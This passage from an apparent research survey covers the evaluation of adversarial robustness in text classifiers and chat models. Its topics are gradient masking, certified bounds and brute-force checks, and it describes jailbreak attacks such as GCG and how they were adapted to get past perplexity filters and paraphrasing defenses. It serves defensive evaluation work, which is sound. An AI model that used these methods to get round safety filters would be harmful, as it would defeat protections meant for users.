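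La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, computed lower and upper bounds on the distance to the nearest wrong answer. They proved the lower bound by putting linear limits on what each layer can output, and found the upper bound by searching through word substitutions. Neither bound relies on sampled gradients. But the lower bound is a distance in embedding space, so it can be far smaller than the distance any actual word swap covers.

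### Scores made for text models

Most scores proposed as attack-free evaluations for text since 2024 do not use gradients. They have other weaknesses, and some of them do involve attacks.

Sun and colleagues' score compares pairs of real texts. For each pair, it divides the difference in the model's loss by the distance between the two texts in one of the model's hidden layers:

$$\sigma^k(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{(x',y')}\left[\frac{|L(x,y) - L(x',y')|}{d_k(x,x')}\right]$$

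A high score means that the model assigns very different losses to texts it represents as similar. Averaged over all layers, the score explained 35% of the variation in TextFooler's success rate across language models trained on IMDB reviews. Adding the models' size and family raised this to 48%. The score is therefore useful only for ranking models roughly.

Flat gradients cannot distort this score, but the temperature can. In a two-class task, the losses of two texts with margins of 4 and −4 differ by exactly 4, and dividing the logits by $T$ shrinks the difference to $4/T$. The distances stay the same because the hidden layers come before the logits. At a temperature of one million, the score is therefore close to zero and the classifier looks almost perfectly robust, although none of its answers has changed. Calibrating the classifier first would guard against this.

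The same weakness may affect a defense by Sun and colleagues that adds the score to the training loss. It raised BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 47.9% to 75.1% under TextFooler and from 45.2% to 84.9% under BERT-Attack. However, a classifier can lower the score by becoming either more robust or less confident, and both attacks depend on its confidence. Repeating the attacks after recalibration would show how much of the gain comes from robustness.

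*A Curious Case of Searching for the Correlation between Training Data* (Cuong, Le and Le, 2024) predicts robustness from 13 features of the texts used for fine-tuning, mainly for classifiers like BERT. Masking can't distort features of the data, but two classifiers fine-tuned on the same texts would get the same prediction even if only one had a defense.

*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) predicts a new chat model's vulnerability by comparing its replies with those of models already tested. It converts the replies into lists of numbers, which places models with similar replies close together, and bases the prediction on the new model's neighbors. The experiment used 79 models and 2,622 prompts. With 50 prompts per model, the best version of an early method scored 0.94 at picking out the most vulnerable quarter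 of models, where 1 is perfect and guessing scores about 0.25.

That version combined the neighbors' results with the share of the 50 prompts that worked on the new model, and gave that share 84% of the weight, so it was mostly a small attack test. The neighbors' results alone scored 0.87. Harmless prompts placed models about as well as typical harmful ones, which suggests that it is possible to make a prediction without attacking the new model. That prediction would still cover only a fixed set of known prompts, and an adaptive attack may do much better than those.

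*Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer et al., 2025) uses fast attacks to predict how robust models are to a full set of slower ones. The predictions ranked models almost exactly as the full set did, with a rank correlation of 0.97, and took about a thousandth of the computation. One of the fast attacks follows the gradient at the embeddings, so masking could distort its results. Another makes the harmful request directly, which masking can't affect.

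Researchers have also returned to extreme value theory, applying it to outputs instead of gradients. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from the most dangerous queries in a test to the worst ones a model will receive in use. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes a similar forecast. If a share $p$ of queries carries a risk above some threshold, the chance of at least one such query among $n$ is $1-(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is one in 10,000, the chance over 10,000 queries is 63%. These forecasts assume that queries arrive at random from a known source, whereas an attacker looks for the worst one.

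### Certified bounds

Masking cannot inflate a certified bound, because the proof covers every allowed change. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) gives the example of an attacker who may make three typos in a 26-letter film-review sentence. If any letter may become any other, there are about 41 million ways to change exactly three.

Interval bounds cover every combination of word replacements at once. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) applies them to synonyms. For each word, the method finds the lowest and highest value that each number in the embedding can take across all allowed replacements. It then works out the lowest and highest possible output of every layer in turn. For example, if one number lies between 0 and 2 and another between −1 and 1, three times the first minus the second must lie between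 −1 and 7. If the lowest possible margin at the end is above zero, no combination of replacements changes the answer.

Goodfellow's staircase does not mislead this calculation, because the calculation tracks values and doesn't use the slope. If the input can be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6, the staircase's output range has about the same width.

The drawback is that the ranges grow, because the method doesn't track how numbers depend on each other. If $a$ lies between 0 and 2, it puts $a - a$ between −2 and 2 instead of at 0. Training a network to keep the final range small helps a great deal. But the error grows exponentially with depth, and *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) got no usable bound for BERT.

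Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, bound the slope instead, which makes their method a proven relative of CLEVER. They calculate a number $M_{ij}$ that the derivative of output $i$ with respect to input $j$ cannot exceed anywhere in the allowed region. The output then changes by at most

$$|F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j|$$

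$M_{ij}$ must hold at every point, not just at sampled ones, so a narrow, steep ramp would make it very large and the certificate worse. The reported certified accuracy on IMDB is 84.3%, about 17 points higher than with interval bounds. The formulas cover convolutional networks, one kind of recurrent network and S4, a newer design for long sequences, but not transformers.

Certificates can also avoid using distance between embeddings. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) points out that the usual slope limits don't directly apply to text, and describes the Levenshtein distance as a replacement. This is the number of character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into another. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) limit how much a convolutional classifier's output can change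 per edit, and get a certificate from a single run of the model. On AG News, they proved that 38.80% of answers stay correct under any one edit and 13.93% under any two. Other answers may also be safe, but the method cannot prove it.

Randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over randomly altered copies of a text, can also give a certificate. It scales to larger models because it treats the classifier as a black box. Suppose each copy loses 90% of its words at random. If an attacker replaces one word, 90% of copies will have lost that word, so the replacement can shift the vote by at most 10 percentage points. Two replacements can shift it by at most 19 points, and three by about 27. A correct answer with 70% of the vote is therefore safe against any two replacements, but not provably against three. The guarantee depends only on the labels the classifier gives the copies, so neither gradients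 nor confidence can affect it. *AdaptDel* (2025) varies the share of deleted words from text to text and obtains stronger guarantees, especially for long texts.

The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the original classifier. Because the vote is estimated from a finite sample, the guarantee holds only at a chosen level of statistical confidence. Altering the text can also reduce accuracy. "Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention" reports that SAFER, an early smoothing method based on synonyms, gained some robustness but reduced accuracy on unattacked texts from 96% to 82%. The paper's own method certified 76.45% of answers on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp.

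Every certificate also depends on its list of allowed changes. Bouri and Saoud note that most certified defenses assume the attacker's synonyms are known, while a real attacker can use any word. If the list allows replacing "movie" with "film" but not with "picture", the proof doesn't cover "picture".

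## How can a test tell masking from robustness in a text model?

For a short text, a tester can try every allowed change and see whether any fools the model, and masking cannot affect the result. Longer texts have too many variants for this, so testers must judge from how different attacks perform. The usual warning signs of masking were developed on image models, and some are much weaker evidence on text.

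### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that suggest a model is masking its gradients. The table restates them for text models and gives a possible cause other than masking for each.

| Sign on images | Version for tokens | Another possible cause on text |
|---|---|---|
| A single-step attack beats a many-step attack | Choosing all swaps from one gradient beats recomputing the gradient after each swap | An early swap rules out a better combination |
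| An attack without the gradient beats one that uses it | A substitution search beats a gradient-guided attack | The gradient is a poor guide to whole swaps |
| An attack with no limit on the change sometimes fails | An attack that may replace every token sometimes fails | The search is too hard |
| Random changes work where a gradient attack fails | Random tokens work where a gradient-guided attack fails | Random tokens cover a wider range of changes |
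| Allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate | Allowing more swaps or added tokens does not raise the success rate | The same number of queries must cover more combinations |

The third sign of masking is that an unlimited attack fails even though success is always possible. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that the attacker could swap the input for one that belongs to another class. The same is true of a text classifier if the tester removes both the limit on changed words and the list of allowed synonyms. A failure then proves that the attack is poor, but the cause could be a hard search rather than masking. An unlimited attack on the embeddings avoids the search problem, so its failure is better evidence of masking, although bad tuning can also cause it, as happened with circuit breakers.

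The fifth sign is unreliable on text because each added token multiplies the number of combinations by the size of the vocabulary. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) ran a version of GCG that also tried to keep its text natural. It succeeded 34% of the time with 5 added tokens, 52% with 10 and only 32% with 20. Image attacks avoid this problem because a larger limit on the change doesn't add pixels.

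### Gradient-free attacks often win on text anyway

On images, the second sign is strong evidence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* advises that gradient-free attacks "should almost always do worse than gradient-based attacks", both on average and on individual inputs. An attacker with white-box access can do everything an attacker with less access can, so a white-box attack that does worse is weaker than it could be.

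That argument applies to the best possible white-box attack, but not to every attack that uses the gradient. On text, the best white-box attack might not use the gradient at all. On SST-2, for example, HotFlip fooled an ordinary BERT classifier much less often than TextFooler did. A tester who applied the rule for images would conclude that the classifier was masking its gradients, even though it had no defense and other gradient attacks worked well on it.

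The test's result depends on which attacks the tester compares, since the version of GBDA that Guo and colleagues transferred from GPT-2 beat BERT-Attack on AG News.

A better test is to run both attacks on an undefended version of the model as well. Let $S$ be the success rate of the substitution search and $G$ that of the gradient attack. The change in the gap between them is

$$D = (S_{\text{defended}} - G_{\text{defended}}) - (S_{\text{undefended}} - G_{\text{undefended}})$$

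Suppose the search succeeds 80% of the time on the undefended model and the gradient attack succeeds 50% of the time. If the defense lowers these rates to 75% and 20%, $D$ is 25 percentage points, which suggests masking. If it lowers them to 50% and 20%, $D$ is zero, because both rates fell by 30 points.

A large $D$ does not prove masking, because a defense trained only on small changes to embeddings could also produce one. The choice of gradient attack also matters. For example, the ASCC defense greatly weakened GBDA but not HotFlip, so a tester would have found strong signs of masking using only GBDA but almost none using only HotFlip.

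### A defense that passed the checklist

A model can also mask its gradients without showing any of the five signs. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed this with parametric noise injection, an image defense that adds random noise to a network's weights or layer outputs. During adversarial training, the network learns how much noise to add. The defense's developers had checked for the five signs and found none.

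Popovic and colleagues attacked adversarially trained ResNet-50 and DeiT-S networks with ten steps of projected gradient descent. They then repeated the attack with gradients averaged over random draws, 25 for ResNet-50 and 5 for DeiT-S. The table shows the networks' accuracy under attack.

| Network and largest change per pixel | Without noise | With noise | With noise, averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
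| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.4% | 70.3% | 62.7% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 27.2% | 31.1% | 25.9% |

The noise seemed to make ResNet-50 almost 10 percentage points more robust at the larger limit, but averaging the gradient showed that the noise had made the network about 6 points less robust. The checklist missed this, probably because the noise blurred the gradient without destroying it. More steps and larger changes would then still help an attack, so nothing would look abnormal.

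Athalye and colleagues warned that their list of signs might not cover every case. Popovic and colleagues say that researchers nevertheless began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defense did not mask gradients. They recommend adding an attack with averaged gradients to the checklist, but concede that some masking could still go undetected. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* has a much longer checklist and describes it as "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation.

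### Planting an adversarial example

The warning signs come from comparing attacks with each other, so they reveal nothing if every attack misses the same adversarial examples. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test an attack on a problem that is certain to have a solution. For an image classifier, the test works as follows:

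1. Make many altered copies of an image, some well within the attack's limit and some exactly at it.
2. Run the copies through the defended network up to its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer to put the original and the inner copies in one class and the copies at the limit in the other.
4. If the new layer separates them perfectly, every copy at the limit is a known adversarial example. Run the attack and see whether it finds one.

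The rest of the network stays the same, so any masking in the earlier layers remains. Zimmermann and colleagues also scale the new layer so its logits cover the same range as the originals, because very large or very small logits can make a weak attack fail.

They applied the test to the attacks that researchers had used to evaluate 13 published defenses, and required each attack to succeed at least 95% of the time. The attacks used on 11 of the defenses failed the test. One of these attacks found an adversarial example in only 4% of cases because the evaluation code let part of the network change during the attack. Fixing that mistake and using more attack steps made it succeed every time. The same changes cut the defense's accuracy under attack from 60.15% to at most 1%.

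Two flawed evaluations passed the test. For one, the test was too easy, since even random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time. In the other, the attack moved images away from the class the model predicted instead of the correct class, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test could not reveal this error because its new classifier always classifies the input correctly before the attack.

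Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with a very hard version of the test and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds. The tester then tries the same number of random changes. If the attack does not clearly beat the random changes, it is too weak to support a claim of robustness. Failing the test is good reason to distrust the evaluation, though passing does not show that the attack is strong enough for the real defense.

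### Tasks that brute force had already solved

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, adapted this idea to language models. They had tried to make chat models produce toxic words with two gradient-guided attacks, GBDA and ARCA. ARCA, from *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023), works like GCG in that it uses gradients to estimate which tokens would help, then runs the model on a set number of candidates. Even with control of 30 tokens, ARCA succeeded at most 8% of the time on Vicuna, a model trained to avoid harmful replies, and GBDA at most 1%, which could mean either that Vicuna was robust or that the attacks were weak.

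To find out, the team built harmless tasks for GPT-2, a small model with no safety training. They took text that GPT-2 nearly always continues the same way, such as "Barack", which it follows with "Obama". They then tried putting up to a million token sequences before that text and looked for rare ones that produced another continuation. For example, if the earlier text opens a square bracket right before the name, GPT-2 may close the bracket instead. An attack passed if it found any sequence that produced the rare continuation.

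The attacker controlled between 2 and 20 tokens in each task. The table shows how many tasks each method solved, including when the attacks could use more tokens than the original solution.

| Tokens the attack could use | Brute force | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number as the solution | 100% | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 100% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 100% | 25.8% | 8.8% |
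| Ten times as many | 100% | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Brute force scored 100% because the test included only tasks it had already solved, so the table does not show that random search is better than using the gradient. The team chose continuations with a probability of about one in a million. If that means one random sequence in a million works, a random search has a 63% chance of success after a million tries and 95% after three million. A fair comparison would give ARCA and random search the same number of runs.

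The results prove that the attacks missed solutions that existed, so their failure on Vicuna was poor evidence of robustness. The results do not show why the attacks missed those solutions. GPT-2 had no defense that might have masked its gradients, which makes a hard search a more likely cause, but an attack on its embeddings would have tested this more directly.

Carlini and colleagues tried continuous attacks on four models that accept images as well as text. They changed the pixels with up to 500 steps of projected gradient descent and no effective limit on the size of the change. The attack succeeded every time on all four models. Each image enters the language model as a set of embeddings, so this success shows that the gradient through the language model was useful. The team conjectured that a better text attack could also make text-only models produce harmful output.

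GCG soon supported the conjecture. In the 2023 experiments by Jain and colleagues, it got Vicuna-7B to comply with 79% of harmful requests. Getting a model to comply is a different goal from making it produce a chosen toxic word, so the figure is only loosely comparable with ARCA's 8%. Nobody appears to have published results for GCG or any later attack on the GPT-2 tasks, so the low scores there only measure the text attacks of early 2023.

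### Trying every variant

When an attack may only replace words from a fixed list, a tester can sometimes find every adversarial example. Suppose five words in a text have eight allowed synonyms each. Counting the original word, each position has nine choices, so the text has $9^5 = 59{,}049$ variants. A classifier that handles 1,000 texts per second can label them all in about a minute. With 20 such words, there are about $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ variants, and labeling them all would take about 385 million years.

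A limit on the number of changed words makes longer texts manageable. The table gives the numbers for a text with 20 replaceable words.

| Most words changed | Variants | Time at 1,000 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 161 | Under a second |
| 2 | 12,321 | 12 seconds |
| 3 | 596,001 | 10 minutes |
| 4 | 20,441,121 | 5.7 hours |
| 20 | $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ | 385 million years |

This method uses only the classifier's labels, so neither hidden gradients nor misleading scores can affect it. It also gives the exact number of texts on which an attack could have fooled the classifier, so the tester can see how far each attack falls short of that number.

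For example, suppose a tester tries every variant of 200 short texts, all of which the classifier initially gets right.

| | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| Texts with at least one adversarial variant | 150 | 120 |
| Texts fooled by a gradient attack | 90 | 30 |
| Texts fooled by a substitution search | 140 | 110 |

The defense raises accuracy under attack from 55% to 85% when measured with the gradient attack alone. The true figures are 25% and 40%, so half of the apparent 30-point gain is real. The gradient attack missed 40% of the vulnerable texts without the defense and 75% with it, while the search missed about 7% and 8%. This pattern suggests that the defense masks the gradient but not the scores.

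A defense may also reduce the number of adversarial variants a text has, say from fifty to one. Most attacks will then fail more often even if the gradient isn't masked. The tester can allow for this by comparing texts with similar numbers of adversarial variants.

Tests of randomized defenses need extra runs. If every variant fools the classifier in 1% of runs, a single pass through 59,049 variants will turn up about 590 apparent successes. Running those variants again will show which ones work reliably.

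Results on short texts may not carry over to long ones, where an attacker has more words to change. For long texts, a certified bound can show how many are provably safe, and running attacks shows on how many the attacks succeed.

### Filters and paraphrasing on chat models

Adaptive attacks usually defeat defenses that filter or rewrite the inputs to image models. Jain and colleagues found that similar defenses did much better on chat models, and suggested that this might be because text attacks are weak.

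One of these defenses was a perplexity filter, which blocks text that a language model finds too improbable. GCG's added tokens usually look like gibberish, and the filter caught nearly all of its texts on five models. The team then adapted the attack by changing its loss to

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{perplexity}}$$

where $L_{\text{target}}$ is low when the model starts to comply, $L_{\text{perplexity}}$ is low when the text looks natural, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the attack almost always got past the basic filter, but only 20% of its texts got past a stricter version that checks ten tokens at a time. With larger values of $\alpha$, the attack stopped working.

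Gradient masking does not explain this, because an attacker can compute a gradient for both parts of the loss. GCG had trouble finding tokens that satisfied both. Jain and colleagues would expect an attack on images to solve such a combined problem quickly. The filters also blocked 6% to 9% of ordinary requests on average.

The other successful defense used ChatGPT to paraphrase each request before the model read it.

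| Model | GCG, no defense | GCG, paraphrased | Harmful request without GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed almost all of the attack's benefit against Vicuna and Guanaco. It could not help much with Alpaca, which complied with most harmful requests anyway, and it lowered the quality of the models' ordinary answers by about 10% to 15%. However, these attacks did not account for the paraphrasing. In a separate trial where the attacker could inspect the paraphrasing model, the team found an input that made that model return all ten tokens of an adversarial text unchanged, so an adaptive attack on this defense looked feasible.

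Jain and colleagues left open whether better text attacks would appear. Later evaluations of similar defenses suggest that much of their apparent strength came from testing them with weak attacks. In 2025, the substitution search by Chen and colleagues succeeded on most requests against Llama-3-8B protected by a filter for unnatural text, and Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defenses they tested.

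In another argument that does not depend on weak attacks, Jain and colleagues propose judging defenses by how much computation an attacker needs, since GCG already takes 100,000 to a million times as much as attacks on images. A defense that greatly increases the computation needed could be useful even if it can be beaten. But that amount falls when someone finds a better attack, so a figure based on GCG alone can quickly become outdated.

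### A protocol for text defenses

Many evaluations of text classifiers still rely on a few standard attacks. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) compared defenses against TextFooler and TextBugger with default settings. They note that the two most widely used text-attack libraries contain only methods from before 2021.

The best defenses in Wang and Lin's comparison trained the classifier at a high temperature. On Rotten Tomatoes film-review sentences, one of them raised DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 9.9% to 47.8%. High-temperature training can make a classifier overconfident, which would mislead TextFooler, and Wang and Lin do not describe recalibrating the classifier before attacking it. Raina and colleagues did recalibrate theirs and found a gain of only 8 percentage points on the same dataset. They used a different training temperature, so the gains are not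 directly comparable, but the difference is large enough to justify repeating Wang and Lin's newer test with recalibration.

The following protocol starts with the checks that take the least effort. The tester should run each check on both the defended model and an undefended model trained on the same data, allowing the same changes to the input text for both.

1. Record the logits on ordinary texts. If the defense has made them much larger or smaller, its scores may mislead an attack. Let the attacks use the logits directly, so that rounded probabilities cannot hide their progress.

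2. Recalibrate the model with a single temperature and attack it again. If fitting the temperature to labeled texts fails, as it can with an underconfident model, choose the temperature at which an attack works best. More flexible methods can make things worse. Raina and colleagues tried Platt scaling, a method that fits more than a single temperature, on their overconfident classifier. It left accuracy under TextFooler at 34.6%, compared with 17.8% after fitting a temperature.

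3. If the defense is random, first fix the random choices and check that the attack works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* advises that a failure at this stage probably means the attack itself is faulty. Then turn the randomness back on, average the scores or gradients over repeated runs, and increase the number of runs until the success rate stops rising. Test the final texts on new random draws.

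4. Run a search that uses only labels. A defense is less likely to block such a search by accident, although the search needs many more queries. If it fools many texts that the other attacks missed, and does so only on the defended model, the defense is probably distorting the scores or gradients.

5. Double the number of queries until the results stop changing. A greedy search can stop improving because it is stuck, so also restart it from different texts and test it on tasks with known solutions. Then combine the attacks text by text. If one attack fools texts 1 to 40 out of 100 and another fools texts 31 to 70, each succeeds 40% of the time, but an attacker who tries both succeeds 70% of the time.

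6. Try every variant of a sample of short texts. If the earlier attacks found nearly all the vulnerable ones, their results on longer texts become more credible. If they missed many, the reported accuracy under attack is too high, and the missed texts are a good place to look for the reason.
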